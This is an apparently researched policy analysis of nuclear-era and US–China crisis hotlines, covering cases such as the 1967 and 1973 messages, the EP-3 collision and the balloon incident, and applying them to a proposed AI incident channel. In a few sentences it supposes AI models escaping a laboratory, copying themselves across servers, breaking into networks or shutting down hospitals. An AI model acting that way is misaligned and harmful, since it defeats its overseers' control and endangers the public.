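President Nixon first used the hotline in December 1971, when India was winning a war against Pakistan and Washington feared that it would go on to attack West Pakistan. His message warned the Soviets, India's allies, that time was short "to avoid consequences neither of us want". His adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that they sent it to keep up the pressure. Moscow replied by the next morning that it was taking the matter up with India. India soon declared a ceasefire in the west, but historians dispute whether it had ever planned to go further, so it is hard to give the message much credit for the ceasefire.

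In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged hotline messages about Israeli breaches of a ceasefire. The most dangerous message of the crisis came a day later, when Brezhnev wrote that he might have to act alone if the United States would not join him in sending troops to Egypt. Dobrynin read this threat to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone, though accounts of the hotline sometimes include it. American forces went on alert around the world that night. Nixon sent his reply to Dobrynin early the next morning, and Moscow then accepted a United Nations force without Soviet or American troops.

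Simon and Simon count the 1967 and 1973 crises among those the superpowers managed through cooperation, and think the hotline helped by letting distrustful leaders act for a few days as if they trusted each other. They acknowledge that they studied only crises that ended well, which is a reasonable way to work out how a hotline might help but can't show how often one does.

President Carter used the line more freely than his predecessors. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) traces his six exchanges with Brezhnev, all of which Carter started.

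| Carter's first message | Subject | Brezhnev's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1977 | Arms control talks | Through ordinary diplomatic channels |
| 5 October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | The next day |
| 17 February 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | The next day |
| 25 September 1979 | A Soviet brigade in Cuba | Two days later |
| 29 December 1979 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | The same day |
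| 3 December 1980 | A possible Soviet invasion of Poland | None |

Brezhnev answered five of Carter's six messages but conceded very little, keeping the brigade in Cuba and his army in Afghanistan. The Soviets did not invade Poland, but they had many reasons not to, and nobody knows whether Carter's warning was one of them. The arms control message alarmed Soviet officials, who took any use of the line very seriously and privately asked Carter not to use it that way again.

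The hotline delivered Carter's message about Vietnam promptly, but the message left out the assurance he meant to give, a failure that matters for any channel meant to clear up suspicion about a third party. China had attacked just after its leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited Washington, and Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that the United States had not colluded in the attack. His message condemned China, lectured Brezhnev about the use of force and urged restraint, but it never explicitly denied collusion. Brezhnev wrote back asking whether the timing was "a simple coincidence".

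### Whether leaders used it "dozens of times"

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, write that the two powers used the hotline dozens of times during the Cold War. That is correct as a count of messages, since the 20 sent in June 1967 and the ten or twelve between Carter and Brezhnev already total at least 30. The number of crises was probably smaller. In 2017 Simon and Simon counted only 11 known episodes, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ puts the figure at about 18. Popular lists, such as Maranzani's for the History channel, add Turkey's invasion of Cyprus and some messages from President Reagan, but few of the texts are public.

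Even the lower count includes Carter's messages, and Simon and Simon think none of his six subjects was a crisis between the superpowers themselves. The line therefore demonstrably calmed very few dangerous confrontations. June 1967 is the best candidate, and October 1973 is a weaker one. The hotline may still have been good insurance if it helped only once in 28 years, but an estimate of q that starts from "dozens" of successes will be far too high.

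### Silence before the war of 1967, and in 1979 and 1983

The superpowers also left the hotline unused in the three weeks before the war of June 1967, although Kosygin did visit the terminal and ask how the machine worked. The hotline might have helped in those weeks, as Egypt expelled United Nations troops and closed a strait that Israel had said it would fight to keep open.

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Officers found the mistake within minutes. There is no record that Washington explained the error over the hotline, and five days later Brezhnev complained through Dobrynin about the danger of such errors.

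No hotline message is known from any of three tense episodes in the autumn of 1983, although the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the line "invaluable in major crises" that year. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. A few weeks later a Soviet satellite indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared an attack.

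American officials did not reassure Moscow about Able Archer largely because they did not realise that anyone there needed reassuring. Petrov's superiors did not want to reveal to the enemy that their warning system was faulty. Both cases failed the first condition, that the side with the knowledge tells the other, and a better hotline would not have helped.

### A duty to report accidents

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. It required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applied when warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each side also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the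 other's direction. They were to send urgent notices over the hotline.

On a plain reading, the agreement described events much like the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. But it required a report only if the event could create a risk of war, and the side with the embarrassing fault decided whether it did. An officer who had already recognised a false alarm could say that the risk was over and nothing needed reporting. The agreement also dealt only with weapons, so it did not require Moscow to report the explosion at the Chernobyl power station in 1986.

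Advance notice of launches worked better, because a government knows the date of a planned launch and can announce it without admitting a mistake. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle such notices, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres opened the next year. Officers staff them day and night and exchange written messages in agreed formats. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the launch site and the area where the missile should land. Later arms control treaties added reports on weapons and inspections. Under one of these, New START, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day.

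The financial cost of this arrangement is a small staffed office and some computer links. Disclosure is the greater sacrifice, since each side tells a rival where its missiles are and when it will test them. Both sides accepted this because each received the same information in return.

The centres have also carried a few messages outside this routine. On 11 September 2001 the Washington centre reportedly sent Moscow a reassurance about the American alert. In a better-known telephone call that day, President Putin told Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that Russia was calling off a military exercise. In 2016 President Obama warned Russia against interfering in the American election. Simon and Simon repeat a report that he used the hotline, but other press accounts said the warning went over a line for cyber incidents, set up in 2013, that runs through the centres. By then,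 Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails, so most of the harm that a warning could have prevented had been done.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier. The Russian Foreign Ministry received the notice, but nobody passed it to the early-warning radar crews. The crews saw a large rocket rise over the horizon, on a path somewhat like that of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

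Some specialists think later accounts exaggerate how close Russia came to launching anything, since relations with the West were good and a single missile would have been an odd way to start a war. But no one disputes that the notice failed. The sender had told the truth early and the receiving government had no reason to doubt it, yet the message stopped at a desk in Moscow. This counts against any estimate of q that treats the other side as one person who either gets a warning or doesn't.

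### Why Moscow answered

The second condition, that the other side answers, has the strongest record. When one leader wrote, the other nearly always replied, usually within hours or a day, in large part because both sides feared nuclear war. Simon and Simon argue that Brezhnev kept answering Carter, whom he had come to despise, mainly because he wanted the line to be available in a later crisis. He ignored Carter's last message only after Carter had lost the election and no longer mattered to the line's future. Governments have a reason to answer if they think they may later need a reply themselves. Some Chinese scholars argue that the United States and China lack the military balance that supported this reciprocity.

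Fear explains less about whether leaders used the hotline, believed the messages or could do something useful in response. Each side could destroy the other in 1983 as surely as in 1973, yet neither used the hotline in 1983. Whether a leader believed a message depended a good deal on whether he could check it. Kosygin could check with Soviet ships what American aircraft were doing, but Brezhnev had no way to find out what Carter and Deng had said in their talks. The leaders also had something useful to do in June 1967, because each superpower had allies it could press to stop fighting, while Carter mostly asked Brezhnev to give up things that Brezhnev wanted to keep.

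Practice made the equipment and procedures reliable. Hourly tests are the most likely reason a message could get from Moscow to the president in eight minutes, and a constant flow of notices has given the officers at the two centres shared forms and habits. The tests trained operators, but the decision to send a message belonged to leaders who had hardly ever used the line. By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic messages travelled as fast as the hotline, so speed no longer justified it. Its remaining advantage was a direct route between leaders that both sides had agreed to take seriously, which Carter weakened somewhat by using the hotline for arms control talks and public quarrels.

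## US–China crisis lines when crises came, 1999–2026

Soviet leaders nearly always answered the hotline, usually within a day. Chinese leaders and officers have more often declined to talk until a crisis was already easing, although their government has agreed to three lines with Washington since 1998.

### Three lines and a 48-hour rule

The leaders' link of 1998 is a secure telephone, unlike the teleprinters that first joined Moscow and Washington. American officials first suggested a military line in 2003, according to SpaceWar's *China And US Nuclear Talks Lead To New Military Hotline*. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reports that the talks moved faster after President George W. Bush raised the idea with President Hu Jintao of China in September 2007. The Pentagon announced a formal agreement on 29 February 2008. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the first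 call that April and used it partly to congratulate General Liang Guanglie on becoming China's defence minister, according to Baker (2008), in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*.

The two countries added video to the Defense Telephone Link in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. The cybercrime hotline would suit an incident in which an AI agent broke into a network better than the other two lines would, but it has played no known part in any crisis.

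Accounts of the Defense Telephone Link often mention 48 hours, sometimes as the notice a caller must give and sometimes as the time allowed for a response. The procedure contains both. It is an annex to a 2014 memorandum on military notifications and is public on the website of the USC U.S.-China Institute. In ordinary times, the side requesting a call should give 48 hours' notice. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours, and the call should preferably be completed within 48 hours of the request. In a crisis, either side may request a call without notice. Elmgren and Koh are right about routine calls, but the 48-hour rule does not explain why urgent calls failed.

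The main weakness is that the procedure is voluntary, and the side receiving a request can comply by refusing in writing within 24 hours. The caller also has to submit a written proposal naming both speakers and giving a reason, which is more like scheduling a meeting than making an emergency call. The drafters did plan for some problems. Either side may offer a substitute if the right general is unavailable, and both should consider an ordinary line if the secure one is down.

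The table covers the main occasions when Americans urgently wanted to reach Chinese leaders or forces.

| Crisis | American attempt | Response | How contact came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Clinton sought a call on the leaders' link | Refused for about five days | China's ambassador brought word that Jiang would talk |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Embassy telephoned the Foreign Ministry; Bush probably sought Jiang | About 12 hours' silence for the embassy, days for Bush | The ministry summoned the ambassador |
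| Seized underwater drone, December 2016 | Ship-to-ship radio | Acknowledged, then ignored | Diplomats arranged its return after five days |
| Fear of an American attack, October 2020 | Milley used the Defense Telephone Link | Answered | The call itself |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Austin and Milley sought their counterparts | No answer | Defence ministers met in November |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin used the Defense Telephone Link | Refused | Senior officers spoke in December |

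### Belgrade, 1999

On 8 May 1999, Beijing time, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three journalists. The American ambassador, James Sasser, apologised to the Foreign Ministry that morning. By the evening, the CIA director and the defence secretary had published a statement saying planners had mistaken the building for a military supply office.

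According to Wu Xinbo's *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* (2008), President Clinton then wrote to President Jiang Zemin on 9 May and tried to call him on the hotline, but the Chinese side declined to arrange the call. Wu, a Chinese scholar, interviewed a senior Chinese diplomat and a senior Chinese military officer, among others. Wu's account is more exact than Elmgren and Koh's statement that hotline calls "went unanswered", because it means that someone in Beijing received the request and refused it. Time also reported that Jiang had refused Clinton's calls.

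Jiang used ordinary embassy channels to agree to talk with Clinton. His ambassador, Li Zhaoxing, delivered the message during a visit to the White House on 13 May 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'*. The presidents spoke the next night, Beijing time, at Clinton's request, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Two weeks later, an American official, Stanley Roth, complained to Congress of an "inexplicable delay", in testimony reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999).

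Wu's account largely explains it. China's leaders settled their conditions on the first morning, and on 10 May the foreign minister demanded an official apology, a full investigation, its results and the punishment of those responsible. Clinton apologised on camera that day and signed a condolence book on the 13th, and Jiang came to the phone only after that.

An earlier call might have helped to calm the crowds who damaged the American embassy in Beijing and burned the consul general's residence in Chengdu, since Chinese media did not broadcast the American apologies until 11 May. It would probably not have settled the dispute over what had happened. Chinese leaders heard the official American explanation within a day, without a hotline, but they never accepted it and suspected a plot by rogue elements in the American military or intelligence services.

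### The EP-3 collision, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, tried to reach the Foreign Ministry that morning. He told The Wire China (2026) that the ministry took no calls from the embassy until about nine in the evening, when it urgently summoned him. Wu puts the first meeting 12 hours after the collision. The delay was partly because it was a Sunday, when the Chinese bureaucracy largely closed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Nearly Out of Control in Early Hours* (2001) reported, and the country's leaders were out of Beijing planting trees. One American diplomat recalled in an oral history published by ADST (2016) that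 there was "no one home" at the ministry.

The larger problem was that Beijing did not know what had happened. Dennis Blair, who then led American forces in the Pacific, learned at a seminar in Beijing some years later that Hainan had sent up five differing reports, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the Communist Party and the governor. Chinese participants told him that they hadn't worked out what to do. Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, adds that most analysts thought the military controlled the information reaching the leadership, which limited what the diplomats could do.

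Accounts differ on whether Bush himself tried to telephone Jiang. His memoir describes about 12 attempts over "several agonizing days", according to a 2021 article in The Wire China, and Michael Green, later an Asia adviser in Bush's White House, gives the same number in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. Dennis Wilder, who ran the CIA's China analysis at the time, also remembers that Jiang and his foreign and defence ministers would not get on the phone.

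Reports from April 2001 suggest the opposite. One carried by Digital Journal describes aides discussing the hotline and judging a call premature. Cole (2001) reports in *China*, a short item on a military news site, that Bush credited the crew's release to his decision not to telephone. Wu criticises Bush for speaking publicly when he could have contacted Jiang privately.

The later accounts are more likely to be right, at least about requests for a call. Wilder was answering anxious questions from the White House that week, and if Jiang was refusing the administration's calls, it had good reason to tell reporters that it had chosen not to make any. The early reports about the hotline could also be accurate if the attempts began a day or two later. But none of these accounts establishes that the attempts went over the hotline, so the 2001 crisis is weaker evidence against the equipment than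 the 1999 crisis.

The crew's release came through Prueher, who signed a letter stating that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. When he suspected that the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his views, he sent them through two men close to Jiang, one of them a bank president. He had made a point of having tea with each of them before the crisis.

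A few weeks before the collision, Blair had the American defence attaché warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. Blair never found out whether the message got beyond that first meeting.

### The calls that worked

In December 2016 a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, near the American ship operating it. The Chinese crew acknowledged radio requests to return the drone and then ignored them. According to Freeman and McFarland, nobody seems to have used the Defense Telephone Link. The case matters for AI because the drone had no crew, and the Americans could learn from the acknowledgement only that the other ship could hear them.

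The Defense Telephone Link's best-known success came four years later. Before the 2020 US election, Chinese officers feared that President Trump would start a clash with China to improve his chances of winning. Chinese participants in Track II talks passed on this concern, which reached the Pentagon. On 30 October, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming.

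Milley spoke to Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, and told him that the American government was stable. The riot made the call more useful but did not prompt it. Milley told the Senate that September that the Chinese had requested the call on 31 December. After critics accused him of going behind the president's back, he also said that civilian officials at the Pentagon had known about both calls.

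Nobody has shown that China was preparing to act on its fear, so it is hard to know how much danger the calls removed. They still gave China the kind of reassurance that Washington had not known to offer the Soviet Union in 1983. The crucial information in 2020, that China was afraid, reached Washington through unofficial talks before the military line was any use.

### Taiwan and the balloon

When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Milley nor Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin could reach a Chinese counterpart. China did not formally suspend the line, but it cancelled several other military talks in protest. Several American officials compared the situation to watching two trains on a collision course. Ignorance was not the main danger that week, since Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone on 28 July and each government knew what the other meant to do.

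On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Wei refused. His ministry said Washington had not created "the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that they were building up links to Xi and other civilian leaders for occasions when the military would not answer. But Wilder says Biden asked for contact with Xi many times during the affair and never got it.

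Of all these crises, the balloon looks most like the accident that advocates of an AI channel have in mind. China's Foreign Ministry said that the balloon was a civilian airship blown off course, and that the ministry had repeatedly told Washington so. The kind of message such a channel would carry did get through, over ordinary diplomatic channels. It failed because American officials thought the balloon was for spying and treated the explanation as a cover story.

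Senior officers resumed contact on 21 December 2023, and defence officials met at the Pentagon the following January, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

Americans are known to have sought an urgent call with a Chinese leader or commander in five crises since 1999, and they got one promptly only in October 2020. That would put the chance of an answer at about 0.2. Using 0.2 instead of 0.4 in the illustrative calculation would halve the channel's yearly saving, from $500 million to $250 million. Five cases are far too few to make the figure reliable, and they are not a fair sample, because successful calls may be reported less often than refusals.

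### Notices before planned events

China has been more forthcoming about actions it planned. In March 1996, before any of the lines existed, it announced the dates and locations of its missile tests and exercises near Taiwan. Wu reports that China also privately assured Washington that the tests and exercises would stay within a limited area, and that American officials promised in return to keep their aircraft carriers out of the Taiwan Strait.

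On 25 September 2024 China fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than 40 years. It told the United States beforehand, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice as a way to prevent misunderstanding. No treaty required this notice, since the two countries have no equivalent of the 1988 US–Soviet agreement on notifying each other of launches. Japan said the Chinese military had given it no notice of the missile.

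There may be more such notices than the public knows of, because under the 2014 memorandum, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, neither side should show a notification to third parties without the other's written consent. But Beijing can decide in advance what to disclose about a launch and when, which it cannot do for an accident, so a government that reliably announces missile tests may still say nothing when an AI system escapes from a laboratory.

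### Military contacts since 2025

In November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland call such announcements a ritual. In May 2026, Xi urged better use of existing diplomatic and military lines. The promise of faster work on military crisis communications, reported by CBS News, followed in September. No crisis comparable to the balloon incident has publicly tested any of this.

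China's willingness to negotiate a crisis line has never reliably predicted whether it would answer one. Talks on the leaders' link followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. In 2014 the two militaries agreed on notifications and rules of behaviour within months of a dispute over American charges against Chinese hackers. In 2020, when relations were bad, they created a crisis communications working group. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values these negotiations mainly as a way to repair the relationship after a crisis. The agreement of September 2026 fits that pattern, so it should barely raise estimates of how likely China is to answer.

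### Why Beijing doesn't answer

The explanation with the most first-hand support is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the top leadership has decided what to say. Wu predicted in 2008 that a military hotline would be of limited use because Chinese officers would say little without approval or would not be allowed to talk. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence. Wilder's Chinese contacts have told him, "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play."

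This explains a delay of hours or days, as in 2001, but not a refusal that lasts months. When China's defence ministry published its reasons for refusing Austin's call in 2023, the leadership had plainly already decided on a position, and Wei could have stated it on the call.

The same constraint would apply to an AI accident, where hours may matter more than they did on Hainan. A company, a provincial government and a regulator could easily give Beijing three different accounts of what a model had done. China's crisis management has probably improved since 2001, and Chinese participants at the seminar Blair attended proudly presented a new system for it. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which should make it clearer who responds within the country. Elmgren and Koh suggest giving a role to the Cyberspace Administration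 of China, the country's main AI regulator, so that a notice reaches technical staff without first going through the political hierarchy. Staff could then read a message sooner, though they would probably still need permission to reply. Jim Moriarty, a diplomat at the embassy in 2001, fears that Xi now makes the decisions alone and doubts that anyone would tell him an unpleasant truth.

Another explanation is that China was bargaining. Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. In an Associated Press story carried by The Independent, Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and shutting channels to show pleasure or displeasure. In 1999 and 2001 China was the injured party and had demands to make. Its policy on the EP-3 crew, in Wu's translation, was "you apologize, we release the crew members". Washington bargained too,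 by ordering its officials to stop socialising with Chinese officials. Jiang also had to consider a furious public, and Wilder's analysts told the White House to expect about a week of official mourning for the pilot before any deal.

After an AI accident, this motive would depend on who seemed to be at fault. Wu observes that Beijing first tries to establish who is responsible for a crisis, and only then to manage it. If an American company's model shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might well want an apology, or looser chip controls, before it discussed anything else. Silence would be a much worse bargaining tactic if the model was still spreading and Chinese engineers needed American help to stop it.

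Some Chinese scholars point to military weakness. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot be as open as the United States while it is the weaker power, and Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua says that China puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Although this is a good reason to hide missiles, it is a poor reason to refuse to listen to an American explanation, since listening reveals nothing. The argument also fits the record poorly, because China's forces grew enormously between 1999 and 2023 and its officials became no more willing to answer. With AI, the argument applies mainly to sending information. A Chinese laboratory that reported an escaped model would reveal how capable its unreleased systems were, and perhaps how far behind they were.

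Beijing also tends to insist on settling the underlying dispute first. Talks on how ships and aircraft should signal to each other stalled because China wanted to agree beforehand on what counted as international waters and airspace, according to Stars and Stripes. Chinese officials see American patrols near their coast as the cause of the danger, and some think crisis lines encourage those patrols. An autonomous drone malfunctioning near Taiwan would raise the same dispute, but a model copying itself across commercial servers would not, unless Beijing treated American technology restrictions as the root cause, much as its delegation did at Geneva.

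Milley's call in October 2020 overcame all of these obstacles, probably because Chinese officials were frightened and wanted to hear what he had to say. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, it was mostly the Americans who wanted to talk. An AI emergency could resemble 2020 if Chinese officials could already see the damage on their own networks but did not know the cause. If the Americans alone knew about the emergency, their warning would look to Beijing like another American request for an urgent call.

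## China's suspensions of dialogue and the price of a channel

Washington loses one conversation when Beijing refuses an urgent call, but when Beijing suspends a dialogue, it withholds every meeting until further notice and can ask for something in return for resuming. In the formula for a channel's yearly value, an unanswered call lowers q, but a suspension can also raise c, the premium.

### The eight measures of August 2022

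On 5 August 2022, three days after Pelosi landed in Taiwan, China retaliated by cancelling three kinds of military contact with the United States and suspending cooperation in five civilian fields. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The defence ministry's spokesman called them a "necessary warning", according to China Daily.

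| Item | When it came back | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders, who run each side's forces in a region | September 2024 | Agreed at the Woodside summit |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | January 2024 | Agreed at Woodside |
| MMCA meetings | April 2024 | Agreed at Woodside |
| Return of illegal immigrants | By June 2024 | No public concession |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Unclear | Unclear |
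| Work against transnational crime | Unclear | Unclear |
| Counternarcotics | November 2023 | The United States lifted a sanction |
| Climate talks | November 2022 | Agreed when Biden and Xi met in Bali |

China's wording left room for the talks to resume. In the literal translation from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (*In Their Own Words*), China cancelled a phone call, a working meeting and a meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA). These were single events, so the arrangements behind them survived and nobody had to negotiate new ones.

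Pelosi had left Taiwan before China announced the measures, so they could not undo her visit. Beijing could use them to punish Washington for the visit and discourage another. They also gave Beijing eight concessions it could make later, at times of its choosing.

### The cyber and arms control talks

In an earlier suspension, China pulled out of a joint working group on cyber security in May 2014, after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. The group was about a year old, and China never revived it. In September 2015, while the United States was openly preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets, Xi and President Obama agreed on a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which later led to the cybercrime hotline. The threat of sanctions probably did more to bring China back than any concession, but the two governments had gone 16 months without a regular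 forum for discussing cyber issues.

China's suspension of nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 is the most worrying precedent for AI. American and Chinese officials had held one round, in November 2023. On 17 July, China's Foreign Ministry said it was holding off on a second because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control until other disputes were settled. The two sides held no further round before the Biden administration ended.

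Those talks also concerned a catastrophe that would hit both countries, and they involved some of the same people. Sun Xiaobo led the Chinese delegation in 2023 as head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Elmgren and Koh note that he is also the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs.

Beijing kept some channels open that year despite the dispute over Taiwan. Officers from both sides met under the MMCA in Qingdao on 6–8 November 2024, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024), although Washington had approved another arms package for Taiwan two weeks earlier. Later that month China's defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet Austin, the first such breakdown in a year according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). China seems to have continued the working-level safety talks while refusing the higher-profile meeting.

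### The price of restarting drug cooperation

Counternarcotics is the clearest case of Washington making a concession to reopen a channel. In 2020 the Commerce Department put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, on its Entity List over alleged abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities. The listing cut the institute off from most American goods. According to Business Recorder, China's ambassador, Qin Gang, called it "shocking" to sanction a body he considered essential to controlling fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths.

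The United States removed the institute from the Entity List effective 16 November 2023, the day after Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), gives no policy reason. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching 2023) quotes the State Department's spokesman calling the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation". Beijing did not present the removal as a favour, and the headline of *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu 2023) described it as Washington rectifying its errors.

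China suspended drug cooperation over Pelosi's visit, but resumed it in exchange for the removal of a sanction imposed two years before the visit. It could likewise suspend an AI channel over one grievance, such as Taiwan, and ask the US to settle another, such as chips, before reopening it.

Washington refused a different Chinese condition for talks in 2023. It had sanctioned General Li Shangfu in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and when he became defence minister in March 2023, China wanted the sanctions lifted before he would meet Austin. Biden said in May that lifting them was under negotiation, but his officials soon denied any plan to do so, and China turned down a meeting in Singapore in June. Xi's government dismissed Li in October, the Woodside summit restored military talks in November, and Austin met Li's successor the following May. Washington restored the talks without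 lifting the sanctions, though it was lucky that Li was dismissed when he was.

### What the restored cooperation delivered

Beijing began by warning Chinese companies against selling precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make fentanyl, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. Soon afterwards, Matthew Axelrod, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that some companies had stopped operating but that it was too early to measure results.

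American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by over a third by the end of 2024, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), a paper in *Science* by Jonathan Caulkins, Keith Humphreys and others. They compared US and Canadian government data with Reddit posts about drug shortages, and suggest that a major disruption in supply, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", explains much of the fall. Axios left out the "possibly" in its headline, *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026).

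The Woodside deal is hard to credit for the fall in overdose deaths, which began in mid-2023, months before cooperation formally resumed. China may have acted early to prepare for the summit, or something else may have happened in its chemical industry. In the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, Caulkins said the common factor behind the American and Canadian declines lay in China, "whether it was official action or otherwise".

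Even so, the deal was probably worth making. A one-third fall from 76,000 deaths a year is about 25,000 fewer deaths. If the resumed cooperation accounted for only 1% of that fall, it saved around 250 lives a year in exchange for letting a police laboratory buy American equipment. The sanction's supporters would answer that its purpose was never commercial, and that trading it away gives other abusers less reason to take American sanctions seriously.

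The United States made another concession in 2025. Trump put a 20% tariff on Chinese goods early that year over fentanyl, then halved it in the autumn after Xi promised tighter control of precursors. In November China began to require export licences for them. Humphreys told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the episode showed how much China "can help us — or hurt us", which is also a fair description of its leverage.

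The effects of the other restored talks are harder to judge. The climate talks led to a joint statement in November 2023 in which both countries promised that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. By mid-2024 China was accepting charter flights of deported migrants again. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years before Woodside, and American officials reported far fewer soon afterwards. But that drop, like the fall in overdoses, began before the relevant meetings resumed. A decision by Xi to calm relations could explain both the drop in risky intercepts and the return of the talks.

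### Talks that Washington stopped

The United States has also withheld contact. President George H. W. Bush suspended military exchanges and arms sales after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and military contacts did not resume until 1993, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service history (Kan, 2014). After the EP-3 collision in 2001, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ruled out ship visits and social contacts and required case-by-case approval for other exchanges. Regular defence talks resumed in late 2002, but no American defence secretary visited China between 2000 and 2005.

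Later administrations did the same on a smaller scale. The Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in 2018 over its military building in the South China Sea. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the balloon, a day before Austin asked for the call that Wei refused. The climate talks that China had restored lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. That October he threatened to call off a meeting with Xi over Chinese export controls on rare earths. Freeman and McFarland add the hollowing out of the Wilson Center and the US Institute of Peace, two institutions funded by Congress that had supported unofficial contacts with China. (Both writers worked at the second until the government shut it.)

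Kan describes military contacts as a "point of leverage" for American leaders too. Chinese officials deciding how much to commit to an AI channel can therefore reasonably ask whether the next president will keep it.

### Taiwan arms sales and the 2026 summit

The agreement to create the incident channel came out of a meeting that China had threatened to cancel. On 12 September 2026, sources told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Beijing would call off Xi's visit if Washington approved new arms for Taiwan first (The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales*, 2026). In May, Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". He approved no new package before the summit, and a $14 billion package was still stalled five days after it (Huizhong Wu, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, 2026). Taiwan's defence minister said that Washington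 had given no notice of a change in policy.

*The Ongoing Taiwan Arms Sales Freeze*, by Hammond-Chambers, blames Trump for the freeze and complains that it is holding up Taiwan's military modernisation. Hammond-Chambers has an interest in the sales because he heads the US-Taiwan Business Council, whose members include arms makers, but the freeze itself isn't in doubt.

Not all of this can be attributed to AI. Trump wanted the summit for tariff cuts and a diplomatic success before the midterm elections, and he would probably have held back the weapons even if nobody had mentioned AI. But when a channel is announced at summits, anything that threatens a summit also threatens the channel.

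### The premium, item by item

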